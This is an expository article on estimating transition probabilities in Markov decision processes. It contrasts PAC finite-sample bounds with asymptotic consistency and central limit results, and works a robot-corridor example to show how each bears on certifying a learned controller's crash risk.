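# Estimating transition probabilities in Markov decision processes: finite-sample (PAC) guarantees, asymptotic consistency and the safety certification of learned controllers

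## Transition probabilities, visit counts and two kinds of statistical claim

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state partly by choice and partly by chance. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state and, for each pair of a state and an action, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution does not depend on earlier states or actions. *Markov Chain Estimation, Approximation, and Aggregation for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Ortner, 2025) traces the model to Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. Since the early 1980s it has been the standard description of an unknown environment in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers in formal verification, who prove properties of systems mathematically, use the same model to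 compute how likely a system is to fail.

Textbook methods for MDPs take the transition probabilities as given. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that in practice these probabilities usually have to be estimated from samples, and that any such estimate may be wrong. There are two kinds of guarantee for these estimates: an error bound that holds at the sample size actually reached, and a proof that the estimate approaches the true value as observations accumulate. The two support different conclusions about whether a controller learned from the data is safe.

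### From counts to an estimate

A robot drives down a partly wet corridor divided into numbered cells. Its states are the cells, plus a crash state that it never leaves. In each cell it can drive fast or slowly. If it drives fast from cell 3, it may reach cell 4, slip and stay in cell 3, or crash. The probabilities of these three outcomes sum to one but are unknown.

A controller, also called a policy, strategy or scheduler, is a rule that picks an action in each state, for instance "fast up to cell 5, slowly after that". A learned controller is one obtained from data or by reinforcement learning. More general controllers may use the whole history or choose at random, but for many goals, including maximizing the probability of reaching a given set of states, they do no better than the best controller with one fixed action per state. Fixing the controller turns the MDP into a Markov chain,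 a process in which chance alone determines each move.

"Fast in cell 3" is a state-action pair, written (s,a). Its visit count N(s,a) is the number of times the robot took action a in state s. Suppose the robot drove fast from cell 3 two hundred times, advancing 180 times, staying put 18 times and crashing twice. The count-based estimate of each transition probability is that outcome's share of the visits, which gives 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

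These shares are also the maximum-likelihood estimates, meaning the probabilities under which the observed data would have been most likely. The lecture note *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* (2008) derives this by writing the probability of an observed sequence as a product in which each transition probability appears as many times as the transition occurred. The product is maximised subject to the constraint that the probabilities out of each state sum to one, since without it the estimates would grow to infinity. Under this constraint, each estimate must be proportional to its count, so it equals the observed share.

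### Bias, consistency and coverage

An estimator is a rule for estimating a quantity from data, and statisticians judge it by how it would perform if the data were collected many times. Its bias is the difference between its average estimate and the true value. The count-based estimate has zero bias when the visit count is fixed in advance. An estimator is consistent if its estimates converge to the true value as visit counts go to infinity. Consistency does not guarantee accuracy at any finite count.

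Neither unbiasedness nor consistency implies the other. An estimator that uses only the first of the robot's 200 visits is unbiased, but its estimate is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't converge to the true probability as visits accumulate. *Inference on Markov Chain* (Chen, 2026) describes a Bayesian estimate that adds a constant to every count before computing shares. Adding one to each of the robot's three outcomes moves the crash estimate from 2/200, or 0.01, to 3/203, or about 0.015. The added counts bias the estimate, but their effect shrinks to zero as the number of real visits grows, so the estimator is still consistent.

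*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Markov Chains* proves consistency using long-run averages. As a run gets longer, the fraction of steps that start in state i approaches the long-run frequency of i, and the fraction that go from i to state j approaches that frequency multiplied by the transition probability from i to j. Dividing the second fraction by the first therefore gives an estimate that approaches the transition probability, provided the long-run frequency of i is above zero. The robot doesn't meet this condition, because it never returns to cell 3 after a crash. Its estimate is consistent only if the robot is restarted after crashes and the number of runs keeps growing.

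A confidence interval is a range computed from the data, and its coverage is the probability, over repeated data sets, that the range contains the fixed true value. In *What Are the Odds?*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) require coverage of at least the stated level for every possible value of the transition probability. Several popular intervals reach that level only on average over all values between 0 and 1. Such intervals can have poor coverage when the true probability is very small, as crash probabilities usually are.

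### Two claims about one number

A "probably approximately correct" (PAC) estimator has an error of at most ε (epsilon) with probability at least 1 − δ (delta) at a stated finite sample size. The precision ε is the largest error the user will tolerate, and δ is the largest allowed probability of exceeding it. Both parameters are unavoidable because a finite sample cannot determine a probability exactly and may be unrepresentative. As Meggendorfer and colleagues remark, even a die that has shown the same face a million times might be fair.

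The two claims, with N for the visit count, look like this:

| | Consistency | PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | For every ε, the probability of an error above ε tends to 0 as N grows | At this N, the probability of an error above ε is at most δ |
| Applied to the robot's crash estimate of 0.01 | The estimate would approach the truth if the visits went on without end | With 200 visits, the error is at most 0.096 with probability at least 0.95 |

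The 0.096 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its expected value. The half-width of the interval is √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), with N = 200 and δ = 0.05. Cutting off the impossible negative part leaves an interval from 0 to 0.106 for the crash probability.

Chen's notes also give the asymptotic normality of the count-based estimate, meaning that for large N its error approximately follows a bell curve with variance p(1 − p)/N, where p is the true probability. Putting in 0.01 for p gives a 95% interval of about 0.01 ± 0.014, seven times narrower than Hoeffding's. This interval's coverage is guaranteed to approach 95% as N grows, but there is no definite guarantee at N = 200. The comparison somewhat overstates the large-sample interval's advantage, because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for counts of successes and failures.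 On the same data, the Clopper-Pearson interval, which Meggendorfer and colleagues also show to have at least 95% coverage at every sample size, runs from about 0.001 to 0.036.

All three intervals start from the same two crashes in 200 steps. Similarly, the two traditions in reinforcement learning share an estimate and differ in the claims made about it. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Kearns and Singh (2002) describe an algorithm that keeps what they call "the obvious statistics", including the observed frequencies of next states, and prove an error bound for those frequencies after a finite number of visits. Chen's consistency result concerns the same frequencies.

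The finite-sample bound implies consistency, because Hoeffding's inequality caps the probability of an error above ε at 2·exp(−2Nε²), which shrinks to zero as N grows. The reverse inference fails because consistency does not specify how fast the error probability shrinks, and the speed may depend on the unknown transition probabilities. In an example that Kearns and Singh use for a related purpose, a process starts in one state and moves to a second with some small probability at each step. If that probability is one in a million, the move takes around a million steps, and until then there are no data on the second state. The process eventually reaches the second state for every non-zero probability, but no single run length is long enough for all such probabilities.

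### Where the two traditions come from

The large-sample theory is older than the finite-sample theory. Anderson and Goodman (1957), in *Statistical Inference about Markov Chains*, derived the maximum-likelihood estimates of the transition probabilities and their asymptotic distribution for repeated observations of a chain. They also gave tests of whether the probabilities are constant over time and of how many previous states the next state depends on. Billingsley (1961), in *Statistical Methods in Markov Chains*, surveyed inference from one long observation of a chain.

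PAC guarantees came from computer science. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, asked which concepts a machine can learn from examples in a polynomial number of steps. According to a later summary with the same title, *A theory of the learnable* (2018), the original condition required that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the learned rule misses at most a share 1/h of the cases that it should accept. The modern version replaces the single parameter h with separate symbols for the error and the probability of failure.

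The early convergence theorems in reinforcement learning were asymptotic. Q-learning, which learns the values of actions without building a model, converges to the optimal values if it visits every state infinitely often. Kearns and Singh knew of no finite-time result for general MDPs before their own, and named work by Fiechter in 1994 and 1997 as the closest in spirit. Their algorithm achieves near-optimal return with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of actions that grows only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states, the relevant time horizon and the largest reward. Over the past two decades, researchers have sought guarantees of the same form in statistical model checking, which estimates from simulated or observed runs whether a probabilistic system meets a formal requirement.

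### How the data arrive

The meaning of a visit count depends on who controls it. Meggendorfer and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the least restricted, an analyst with a good simulator can place the robot in any cell, choose any action and draw as many samples as the budget allows, so the analyst chooses every N(s,a).

In the second arrangement the analyst can only start runs from an initial state, so the counts for cell 9 depend on how often the robot reaches it. In Chen's variance formula for many short chains, precision depends on the number of runs multiplied by the expected number of visits per run. For the same precision, a cell that the robot enters once in a hundred runs therefore needs about a hundred times as many runs as a cell that it enters once in every run. Kearns and Singh made the stricter assumption that there are no restarts, and criticised Fiechter's "reset"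 button as a simplification of the learning problem.

The third arrangement is a fixed log of past interactions. If a cautious operator always drove slowly through cell 3, the count for driving fast there is zero and the count-based estimate is zero divided by zero. Consistency guarantees nothing for that state-action pair, because its count will never grow. Under any of the three arrangements, the analyst may know which transitions are possible but not their probabilities (the grey-box setting), or may know neither (the black-box setting).

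### One probability, the whole model, or the controller's value

We also have to specify what an error statement covers. It may cover only one transition probability, such as the 0.01 above, or the whole model, with every transition probability inside its interval at once. The usual way to cover the whole model is to divide δ equally among the transitions, so that their failure probabilities add up to at most δ. A corridor with ten cells, two actions and three outcomes per cell-action pair has 60 transitions, so a total δ of 0.05 leaves about 0.0008 for each. At 200 visits per pair, this increases Hoeffding's half-width from 0.096 to 0.139. The increase is modest because the half-width depends on δ only through a logarithm.

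For safety, the quantity to estimate is the controller's value, which here is a reachability probability, the chance that the robot ever enters the crash state. Calculating it as if the estimated transition probabilities were the true ones gives the plug-in value. Suppose the controller always drives fast and all ten cells behave like cell 3. In each cell the robot keeps trying until it advances or crashes, and it crashes with probability 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), about 0.011. Over ten cells, the plug-in crash probability is 0.105. If the true crash probability per step were 0.02, with 0.89 for advancing, the total would be 0.199. An error of one percentage point in the crash probability per step therefore produces an error of more than nine points in the value.

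Kearns and Singh's simulation lemma bounds this growth in general. To keep a controller's return over T steps within ε of the truth, it is enough to know every transition probability and average reward to a precision of the order of (ε/(number of states × T × largest possible return))². Ortner likewise concludes that a guarantee covering any controller needs precise estimates for all state-action pairs, since his bounds depend on the largest error anywhere in the model. A guarantee for a single controller needs less. If the robot always drives fast, the probabilities for driving slowly don't affect its crash risk. Model-based methods in statistical model checking still tend to estimate the whole model, using an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability.

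Suppose that a customer accepts the robot if its crash probability over the corridor is at most 0.12. The plug-in value of 0.105 meets the requirement. But a robot with a true crash probability of 0.02 per step, and so a real risk close to 0.20 over the corridor, would crash no more than twice in 200 trial steps about 24% of the time, and would then pass. The customer cannot tell from the figure 0.105 alone whether this has happened. The problem is worse if a learning algorithm uses the same data both to choose the controller and to assess it. An algorithm that compares many controllers and keeps the one with the lowest estimated risk tends to favour those whose crash counts were low by luck. The chosen controller's plug-in value is therefore too optimistic on average, even if each transition estimate is unbiased on its own.

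## The case for finite-sample guarantees

A PAC bound on the whole model remains valid even if an algorithm picks the controller with the lowest estimated risk. If every transition probability lies in its interval, the intervals are correct whichever controller the algorithm picks. Supporters of PAC guarantees also want a claim about the data they have, because any robot goes into service with only a finite amount of experience. Strehl, Li and Littman (2009) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that the early convergence proofs in reinforcement learning guarantee nothing about performance after finite experience.

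The bound must also hold for every possible true value, because nobody knows the true value when deciding whether to accept the robot. Suppose the customer accepts a robot only if the upper end of its 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the crash probability per step is below some limit. A robot whose true crash probability is above the limit can pass only if the entire interval is below that probability. The chance of this is at most 0.025, whatever the true value is. By comparison, a robot with a crash probability of 0.02 per step had a 24% chance of passing the plug-in test. The 0.025 describes how the test performs over many data sets. The probability that a robot that has passed is safe also depends on how common safe robots are, so it need not be 0.975.

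This protection also means that safe robots may fail certification. The customer's limit of 0.12 on the probability of a crash over the whole corridor corresponds to about 0.0116 per step. With 200 visits, the upper end of the interval is about 0.018 even if the robot never crashes, so no robot can pass until the customer collects more data.

### How many visits Hoeffding's inequality requires

A state-action pair leads to a given outcome, such as a crash, with true probability p. Each of the N visits to the pair is an independent draw that either ends in a crash or doesn't. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the observed share of crashes exceeds p by ε or more.

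For any positive number λ, an error of this size means that exp(λ × (crashes − Np)) is at least exp(λNε). Markov's inequality limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, so the probability of the error is at most exp(−λNε) times the average of exp(λ × (crashes − Np)). Because the visits are independent, this average is a product of N equal factors, one per visit. Hoeffding proved that each factor is at most exp(λ²/8) when the quantity recorded at each visit stays between 0 and 1. The probability of the error is therefore at most exp(−λNε + Nλ²/8). This bound is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2Nε²).

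Errors in the other direction have the same cap, so the probability of an error of at least ε either way is at most 2·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The bound does not depend on the true probability p, so the guarantee holds for every p. In statistical model checking, this bound for success counts is often named after Masashi Okamoto, who published it in 1958, five years before Hoeffding's more general result. The formula assumes that the analyst fixed N in advance. It needs a correction if the visit count depends on chance or on when the analyst decides to stop.

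To estimate the crash probability to within 0.01 with probability 0.95, the analyst needs ln(40)/0.0002 visits, or 18,445 after rounding up. Even this precision is modest for a rare event, because an estimate of 0.01 could come from a robot that almost never crashes or from one that crashes on 2% of its steps.

If a model has 1,000 transitions, all 1,000 estimates may need to be within 0.01 at once. The probability that at least one estimate misses is no more than the sum of their separate error probabilities, a rule called the union bound. Dividing δ equally among the estimates therefore allows each an error probability of 0.00005, which raises the requirement to about 52,983 visits per state-action pair. This is less than three times the number needed for a single estimate. The requirement grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks or the number of estimates rises, but it grows with the square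 of 1/ε, so an error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many visits.

The required number of visits applies to each state-action pair because every visit to a pair provides information about all of its possible outcomes. If every pair has two outcomes, the 1,000 transitions belong to 500 pairs, and the analyst needs about 26.5 million visits in total.

### The Clopper-Pearson interval

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any random quantity between 0 and 1, and this generality makes it loose for crash counts. The number of crashes in N visits follows a binomial distribution, which the Clopper-Pearson interval uses directly. The interval contains every crash probability p that a statistical test would not reject given the observed count. For k crashes, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer crashes would have probability δ/2, and the lower limit is the value at which k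 or more would have probability δ/2. For example, a robot with a true crash probability of about 0.036 would crash at most twice in 200 steps 2.5% of the time, so the upper limit for two crashes in 200 steps is about 0.036 when δ = 0.05.

The coverage guarantee follows from this construction. The upper limit falls below the true p only if the number of crashes is so low that a count this low or lower has probability less than δ/2, so this error has probability less than δ/2. The same argument applies to the lower limit, so the interval misses the true p with probability at most δ. Since counts are whole numbers, the two error probabilities usually add up to less than δ. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that the coverage is therefore higher than 1 − δ for many values of p.

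The Clopper-Pearson interval improves most on Hoeffding's when events are rare. If 184 of 18,445 visits end in a crash, Hoeffding's interval runs from 0 to 0.02, while the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 0.0086 to 0.0115. With only 800 visits, eight of which end in a crash, both Clopper-Pearson limits are within 0.01 of the estimate.

An analyst who plans the data collection can't rely on such a favourable result, however. Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that the Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when exactly half of the visits have the outcome in question. A sample size that suffices for every possible result has to allow for this case:

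| Visits per pair | One transition (δ = 0.05) | 1,000 transitions (δ = 0.00005 each) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, ε = 0.01 | 18,445 | 52,983 |
| Clopper-Pearson, ε = 0.01 | about 9,700 | about 41,200 |
| Hoeffding, ε = 0.001 | 1.84 million | 5.30 million |
| Clopper-Pearson, ε = 0.001 | about 0.96 million | about 4.1 million |

In the worst case, Clopper-Pearson cuts the number of visits needed roughly in half for a single transition, but only by about a fifth for 1,000. Meggendorfer and colleagues likewise found smaller savings at smaller values of δ. They recommend Clopper-Pearson for observed shares near 0 or 1, where crash frequencies usually lie. For shares near one half, they prefer a version of the Wilson score interval that corrects for counts being whole numbers. Hoeffding's inequality is still useful for quantities that aren't counts of successes, such as an average reward.

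### Bounding a whole distribution

Tsachy Weissman and colleagues published a bound in 2003 that covers all the outcomes of a state-action pair together. It applies to the L1 distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the sum of the absolute errors over all outcomes. With n possible outcomes and N samples, the probability that this distance is ε or more is at most (2ⁿ − 2)·exp(−Nε²/2).

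The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound. The errors of all outcomes sum to zero, so the L1 distance is twice the total error on the outcomes whose estimated probabilities are too high. Those outcomes form one of 2ⁿ − 2 possible sets, excluding the empty set and the full set, for which the error is always zero. For each set, the probability that the total error is at least ε/2 is at most exp(−Nε²/2) by Hoeffding's inequality, and summing over the sets gives the bound.

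For the robot's three outcomes and 200 visits, the L1 distance is at most 0.219 with probability 0.95, so no single probability can be wrong by more than half of this, or 0.109. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each outcome with a third of δ gives exactly the same bound, because every set in the L1 argument contains either one outcome or all but one. The two methods also agree for two outcomes.

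Separate Hoeffding intervals and the L1 bound differ when a state-action pair has many outcomes. With ten outcomes and 200 visits, the separate intervals limit each error to 0.122, while the L1 bound limits each to 0.158. The separate intervals allow the ten errors to add up to as much as 1.22, but the L1 bound keeps their sum below 0.315. Separate intervals are therefore tighter for a single crash probability, and the L1 bound is tighter for quantities that depend on the whole distribution, such as the average value of the next state.

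Two learning algorithms, MBIE and UCRL2, use L1 bounds. Meggendorfer and colleagues prefer separate intervals because the L1 method scales poorly with the number of outcomes. An analyst can also rewrite a model so that every pair has only two outcomes. The L1 bound then reduces to Hoeffding's inequality, and Clopper-Pearson improves on it.

### Dividing the error allowance

The union bound allows for the worst case, in which no two errors ever occur together. If the analyst draws a fixed number of samples from each state-action pair, the samples from different pairs are independent. Errors then sometimes coincide, so the probability of at least one is slightly less than the sum. Meggendorfer and colleagues use this by multiplying probabilities of success. With K pairs, the intervals for each pair need to be all correct with probability only (1 − δ)^(1/K), since K such probabilities multiply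 to 1 − δ. Within a pair, the union bound is still necessary, because the shares of the outcomes sum to one and are therefore dependent.

The gain from using independence is small. Suppose again that 1,000 transitions belong to 500 pairs with two outcomes each. Only one outcome per pair needs an interval, since the other probability is one minus the first. This alone reduces Hoeffding's requirement from 52,983 to about 49,500 visits per pair. Using independence as well raises the error allowance per pair from 0.0001 to about 0.0001026, which saves about 130 more visits per pair.

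Leaving out transitions that don't affect the property of interest frees more of δ for the rest. If one action in a state leads to the goal with certainty, the maximum probability of reaching the goal from that state is 1 whatever the other actions do, so those actions need no share of δ.

### How many samples a learner needs

Bounds on transition probabilities don't directly show how much data a learning algorithm needs to find a good controller. Most of the theory on this question concerns discounted rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with the discount factor γ below 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no controller's total discounted reward can exceed 1/(1 − γ). This number also serves as a rough planning horizon.

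Kearns and Singh's algorithm, called E3 for "Explicit Explore or Exploit", treats a state as known once it has enough visits for an accurate estimate. It either uses the known part of the model to collect reward or heads for states that are still unknown. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, combines exploring and exploiting in one rule. It uses count-based estimates from the first m visits for every state-action pair with at least that many, and assumes the highest possible value for all other pairs. The best controller for this optimistic model either earns a high reward or gathers data on a pair with fewer than m visits.

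Strehl and colleagues analyse such algorithms using the PAC-MDP definition. They count the time steps at which the value of the algorithm's current policy is more than ε below that of the best possible policy. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, with probability at least 1 − δ, this count stays below a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ). They assume finitely many states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and one continuing run without restarts.

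For S states and A actions, their bound for R-MAX is of order S²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶), ignoring logarithmic factors. The factor S²A appears because the proof requires an accurate estimate of every transition probability. Delayed Q-learning, which stores one value per state-action pair instead of a model, has a bound of order SA/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸). This is better when there are many states but worse for small ε and long horizons. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of (SA/ε²)·ln(S/δ) steps in the worst case.

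PAC-MDP is a weak guarantee for safety. As Strehl and colleagues say, it doesn't restrict when the bad steps occur or how bad they are. A robot could satisfy it and still crash at any of the permitted bad steps, including late in its service life. The guarantee is about how efficiently a controller learns, whereas the customer in the corridor example wants a limit on the risk of one finished controller.

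An analyst needs less data with a simulator that can draw samples from any state-action pair. Gheshlaghi Azar, Munos and Kappen (2013), in *Minimax PAC bounds on the sample complexity of reinforcement learning*, study the simplest method for this setting, which draws the same number of samples from every pair, computes the count-based estimates and solves the resulting model as if it were the true one. They assume a finite MDP and known rewards between 0 and 1. With K state-action pairs, a total of order K·log(K/δ)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples is enough to estimate the optimal values to within ε. The same order is enough to find a controller within ε of the best, but they prove this only for small ε.

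A direct use of Hoeffding's inequality would give a fourth power of 1/(1 − γ) instead of a third, because it only takes into account that values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality, which takes variance into account, and show that the variance of the total discounted reward follows a recursion like the one for values. The errors therefore cannot be large at every step of the horizon at once. The number of samples per state-action pair in their bound grows only logarithmically with the size of the model, and is smaller than the number the L1 bound requires to estimate each distribution accurately. Finding a good controller can therefore take less data than learning the whole model accurately.

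They also claimed a matching lower bound for all algorithms, which would make their rate minimax, the best any method can achieve on the hardest MDPs. But Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, report gaps in that proof. They prove a lower bound of the same order for sample sizes fixed in advance, and prove that the simple method reaches this order for every useful value of ε. This settles the rate for non-adaptive sampling up to a constant factor.

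### Logged data

A fixed log is harder, because the operator may have chosen each action based on everything that had happened before. Banerjee, Honnappa and Rao (2022), in *Offline Estimation of Controlled Markov Chains*, study one run of m steps with d states and k actions. They bound the largest L1 error of the count-based estimates over all state-action pairs.

Since the analyst has no control over the data, they need assumptions about how the log was generated. At any point in the run, the expected time until the next visit to each pair must be below a fixed number T. Because dk pairs share the m steps, T has to be larger than dk/2. Some randomness must also persist, so at every step there must be a group of pairs whose probability stays a fixed distance away from both 0 and 1. Finally, the effect of the current state and action on the distant future must fade fast enough that its sum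 stays bounded however long the run is, a condition called mixing.

Under these conditions, the L1 error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the run is longer than the larger of two terms. One is of order (T/ε²)·log(dkT/(ε²δ)), and the other grows with T²·log(dk/δ) and with constants that describe the randomness and the mixing. If the influence of the past fades exponentially, a shorter run is enough, and Banerjee and colleagues prove that the count-based estimate is then minimax up to logarithmic factors for ε below 1/32. They describe the saving as a reduction from order d²k² samples to d²k, but elsewhere the paper gives the minimax rate as dk.

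Part of their lower bound arises because a run too short to visit every pair leaves at least one pair with no data, and no estimator can recover that pair's probabilities. The cautious operator's log from the corridor fails the return-time condition, because the expected time until the next fast drive through cell 3 is infinite.

### Worst-case rates and particular systems

A common objection is that these rates give little indication of how much data a particular system needs. A rate omits a constant factor and describes the hardest MDP in a large class. Strehl and colleagues concede that their bounds "can be too conservative for MDPs encountered in practice". In *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains*, Su, Banerjee and Klabjan (2025) make a similar criticism of the bounds for logged data, which Banerjee had helped to prove. They write that PAC theory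 "does not always align with reality" and that it leaves open how the estimation error is distributed in large samples.

Zurek and Chen state their constants explicitly, which shows how much a constant can matter. Take an MDP with ten states, three actions, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, and a target error of 0.1 on a scale of values from 0 to 10. Their upper bound guarantees success with about 1.26 billion samples per state-action pair. Their lower bound shows only that an average below about six per pair can't be enough for every such MDP. The two bounds match in the usual sense of having the same order. Zurek and Chen say of a related bound that they didn't try to optimise the constants, so the true requirement could lie anywhere in this range.

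The objection is correct about sample sizes that an analyst derives from a rate before seeing any data. It is much weaker against intervals computed from the counts themselves, which have explicit constants and, with Clopper-Pearson, narrow when the observed share is near 0 or 1. The history of statistical model checking supports this distinction. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) describes an earlier PAC algorithm, based on Delayed Q-learning, that would have had to simulate even a 12-state Markov chain for longer than the age of the universe before updating a single value.

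Their own algorithm builds a partial model and gives every relevant transition an interval whose width depends on its visit count. It kept the same type of guarantee and often produced reasonably precise bounds on standard benchmarks within minutes. Meggendorfer and colleagues later reduced the number of samples by up to another two orders of magnitude, using tighter intervals and a better division of δ. Much of the sampling that PAC guarantees seemed to require was therefore due to loose methods, which could be improved without weakening the guarantee.

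The objection is harder to answer for logged data. The bound of Banerjee and colleagues contains an unspecified constant and depends on the return time T and on the speed of mixing, which can't be determined from the log alone. An analyst can't use it to calculate an error bound for a particular log without outside knowledge of how the operator chose the actions.

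## The case for consistency and large-sample approximations

For a fixed log, the large-sample approach lets the analyst calculate an error estimate from the counts alone. The theory assumes that the operator keeps returning to every state-action pair and that the influence of the past fades. But the formula for the confidence interval doesn't include the return time or the speed of mixing, so the analyst doesn't need to know them.

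The broader argument is that a PAC bound must hold for every possible transition probability, so it is as wide as the least favourable one requires, whereas the customer's robot has only one crash probability. The limiting distribution describes how far estimates of that probability tend to fall from its true value. Analysts can use it to calculate narrow intervals, test a model against data and work out the error in a controller's value.

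### From the law of large numbers to the Wald interval

We can prove consistency by supposing that each state-action pair comes with an endless list of next states, drawn independently from the true distribution. Whenever the robot takes that action in that state, it moves to the next entry on the list. The robot's path has the same distribution as in the original process, even if the operator reacts to the whole past, because the operator cannot see entries the robot has yet to reach.

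After N visits, the estimated crash probability is the share of crashes among the first N entries. The entries are independent, and each is 1 (a crash) with probability p and 0 otherwise, so their average has variance p(1 − p)/N. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most p(1 − p)/(Nε²), which tends to zero as N grows. By the strong law of large numbers, the share also converges to p with probability one as N grows. The estimate is therefore consistent even when N is random, provided that N grows without limit.

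The limiting distribution comes from the same product of factors as Hoeffding's inequality. Let X be 1 for a crash, which has probability p, and 0 otherwise. If the total deviation over N visits is divided by √N, each visit contributes a factor equal to the average of exp(λ(X − p)/√N). This factor is 1 + λ²p(1 − p)/(2N), plus terms that vanish faster than 1/N. The product of N such factors tends to exp(λ²p(1 − p)/2), which is the average of exp(λZ) when Z is normal with mean zero and variance p(1 − p). For large N, the error of the estimate is therefore approximately normal with variance p(1 − p)/N. Hoeffding's factor exp(λ²/8) is the same limit with p(1 − p) replaced by its largest value, 1/4, which it reaches only at p = 1/2.

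A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. Using the observed share p̂ in place of the unknown p gives the Wald interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald:

p̂ ± 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/N)

Substituting p̂ for p in the variance makes no difference in the limit, because p̂ is consistent. To estimate p to within ε, the analyst needs about 1.96²·p(1 − p)/ε² visits. For p = 0.01 and ε = 0.01 this is 381 visits, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445. Using the normal approximation with the worst-case variance of 1/4 reduces the requirement to 9,604. The rest of the reduction comes from using the variance at p = 0.01, which is about 25 times smaller.

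With 381 visits, the analyst should expect only about four crashes. For rarer events, the Wald formula still requires just under four expected occurrences whenever the tolerated error equals the probability itself. A normal approximation is doubtful with so few, and the interval's true coverage can be well below 95%. Most of the gap between 381 and 18,445 visits comes from using Hoeffding's inequality, since 800 visits with eight crashes were enough for the Clopper-Pearson interval.

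### A limit theorem for logged data

Su and colleagues prove a central limit theorem for systems with finitely many states and actions, where each action in the log may depend on everything that happened before it. They multiply the error in each estimated transition probability by the square root of the number of visits to its state-action pair. As the log grows, the joint distribution of these scaled errors approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. In the limit, the scaled error for a transition with probability p has variance p(1 − p), the scaled errors for two outcomes of the same pair with probabilities p and q have covariance −pq, and errors for different pairs are independent. Independent draws would give the same variances and covariances, so the Wald interval keeps its usual form.

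The scaling factors are random because they depend on the visit counts, which are random. Each state-action pair needs its own factor because the counts may differ in size and grow at different rates. For example, a log may contain 5,000 slow drives through cell 3 and only 200 fast ones.

The theorem requires that, given the past, the expected wait for the i-th visit to any pair grows no faster than i^α, for some α between 0 and 1. This is weaker than the fixed limit on return times in the PAC result of Banerjee and colleagues. Under this condition, Su and colleagues prove that the expected number of visits to each pair in a log of n steps grows at least as fast as n^(1/(1+α)). If α = 1/2, the wait for the 10,000th visit can be 100 times as long as the wait for the first, and the first N visits can take on the order of N^(3/2) steps. In a log of a million steps, the expected number of visits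 to each pair is then at least on the order of 10,000, and the error may shrink only in proportion to the inverse cube root of the log's length.

The log must also mix, in the same sense as for the PAC result. Su and colleagues give sufficient conditions for this: the operator's choice depends only on the current state and the time, and every action can lead from any state to any other with at least some fixed probability. The corridor fails the second condition because the robot can't jump from cell 3 to cell 9. The log may still mix if the robot is restarted after crashes, but the analyst would have to show this another way.

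The proof uses the lists of next states described above and compares the log with an idealised sample in which each pair has exactly its expected number of visits. A lemma proves only that the ratio of actual to expected visits tends to one, but the step that relies on it, as printed, assumes the two counts are closer than that. The gap looks repairable, because Francis Anscombe's 1952 theorem on sums with a random number of terms requires only that this ratio tends to one. A more practical limitation is that the paper's theorem gives no rate of convergence and the paper has no simulations, so it is unclear from the paper how long a log must be before the normal approximation is good. Su and colleagues leave practical error bars for a controller's value to future work.

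### From transition errors to the controller's value

Su and colleagues extend the theorem to the discounted value of any fixed controller whose action probabilities depend only on the current state, provided that every pair also takes up a positive share of the steps in the long run. At each state, errors in the transition probabilities change the expected value of the next state, and the error in the plug-in value is the discounted sum of these changes along the controller's path. In the limit, this is a fixed weighted sum of jointly normal errors, so it is also normal, and its variance can be estimated from the data.

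The same reasoning applies to the probability of a crash in the corridor, where there is no discounting. Suppose an analyst samples the fast action 200 times in each of the ten cells and gets the same counts in each as in cell 3. The plug-in crash probability is 0.105, and the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.061 to 0.148. An analyst who instead calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for each cell, with a tenth of δ for each, has to allow for a crash probability over the corridor of up to 0.43. This bound is higher because it allows all ten estimates to be too low at once, whereas independent errors partly cancel.

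The customer's limit of 0.12 lies inside the narrower interval, so this analyst can't certify the robot yet either. If the observed shares stayed the same, about 1,600 visits per cell would bring the upper end down to 0.12.

For a controller chosen from the same data, Su and colleagues show that the plug-in value of the best controller in the estimated model has a normal limit centred on the true optimal value. The optimism from picking the best-looking controller therefore disappears in the limit, even relative to the random error. This result requires a clear winner, and their condition as stated is that every other controller is worse from every starting state. The corridor violates this condition, because changing the action in cell 3 does not affect a robot that starts in cell 9. If two controllers are equally good, choosing the one with the higher estimated value gives an upward bias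 that shrinks no faster than the random error.

Consistency of the chosen controller does not require one controller to be clearly best. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) bounds the loss from using a controller that is optimal for an approximate model. With known costs and discount factor β, the loss is at most 2β/(1 − β) times the largest error in the expected value of the next state. In a finite MDP this error tends to zero if all the transition estimates converge, so the controller becomes nearly optimal. But the multiplier grows with β, from 18 at β = 0.9 to 198 at β = 0.99.

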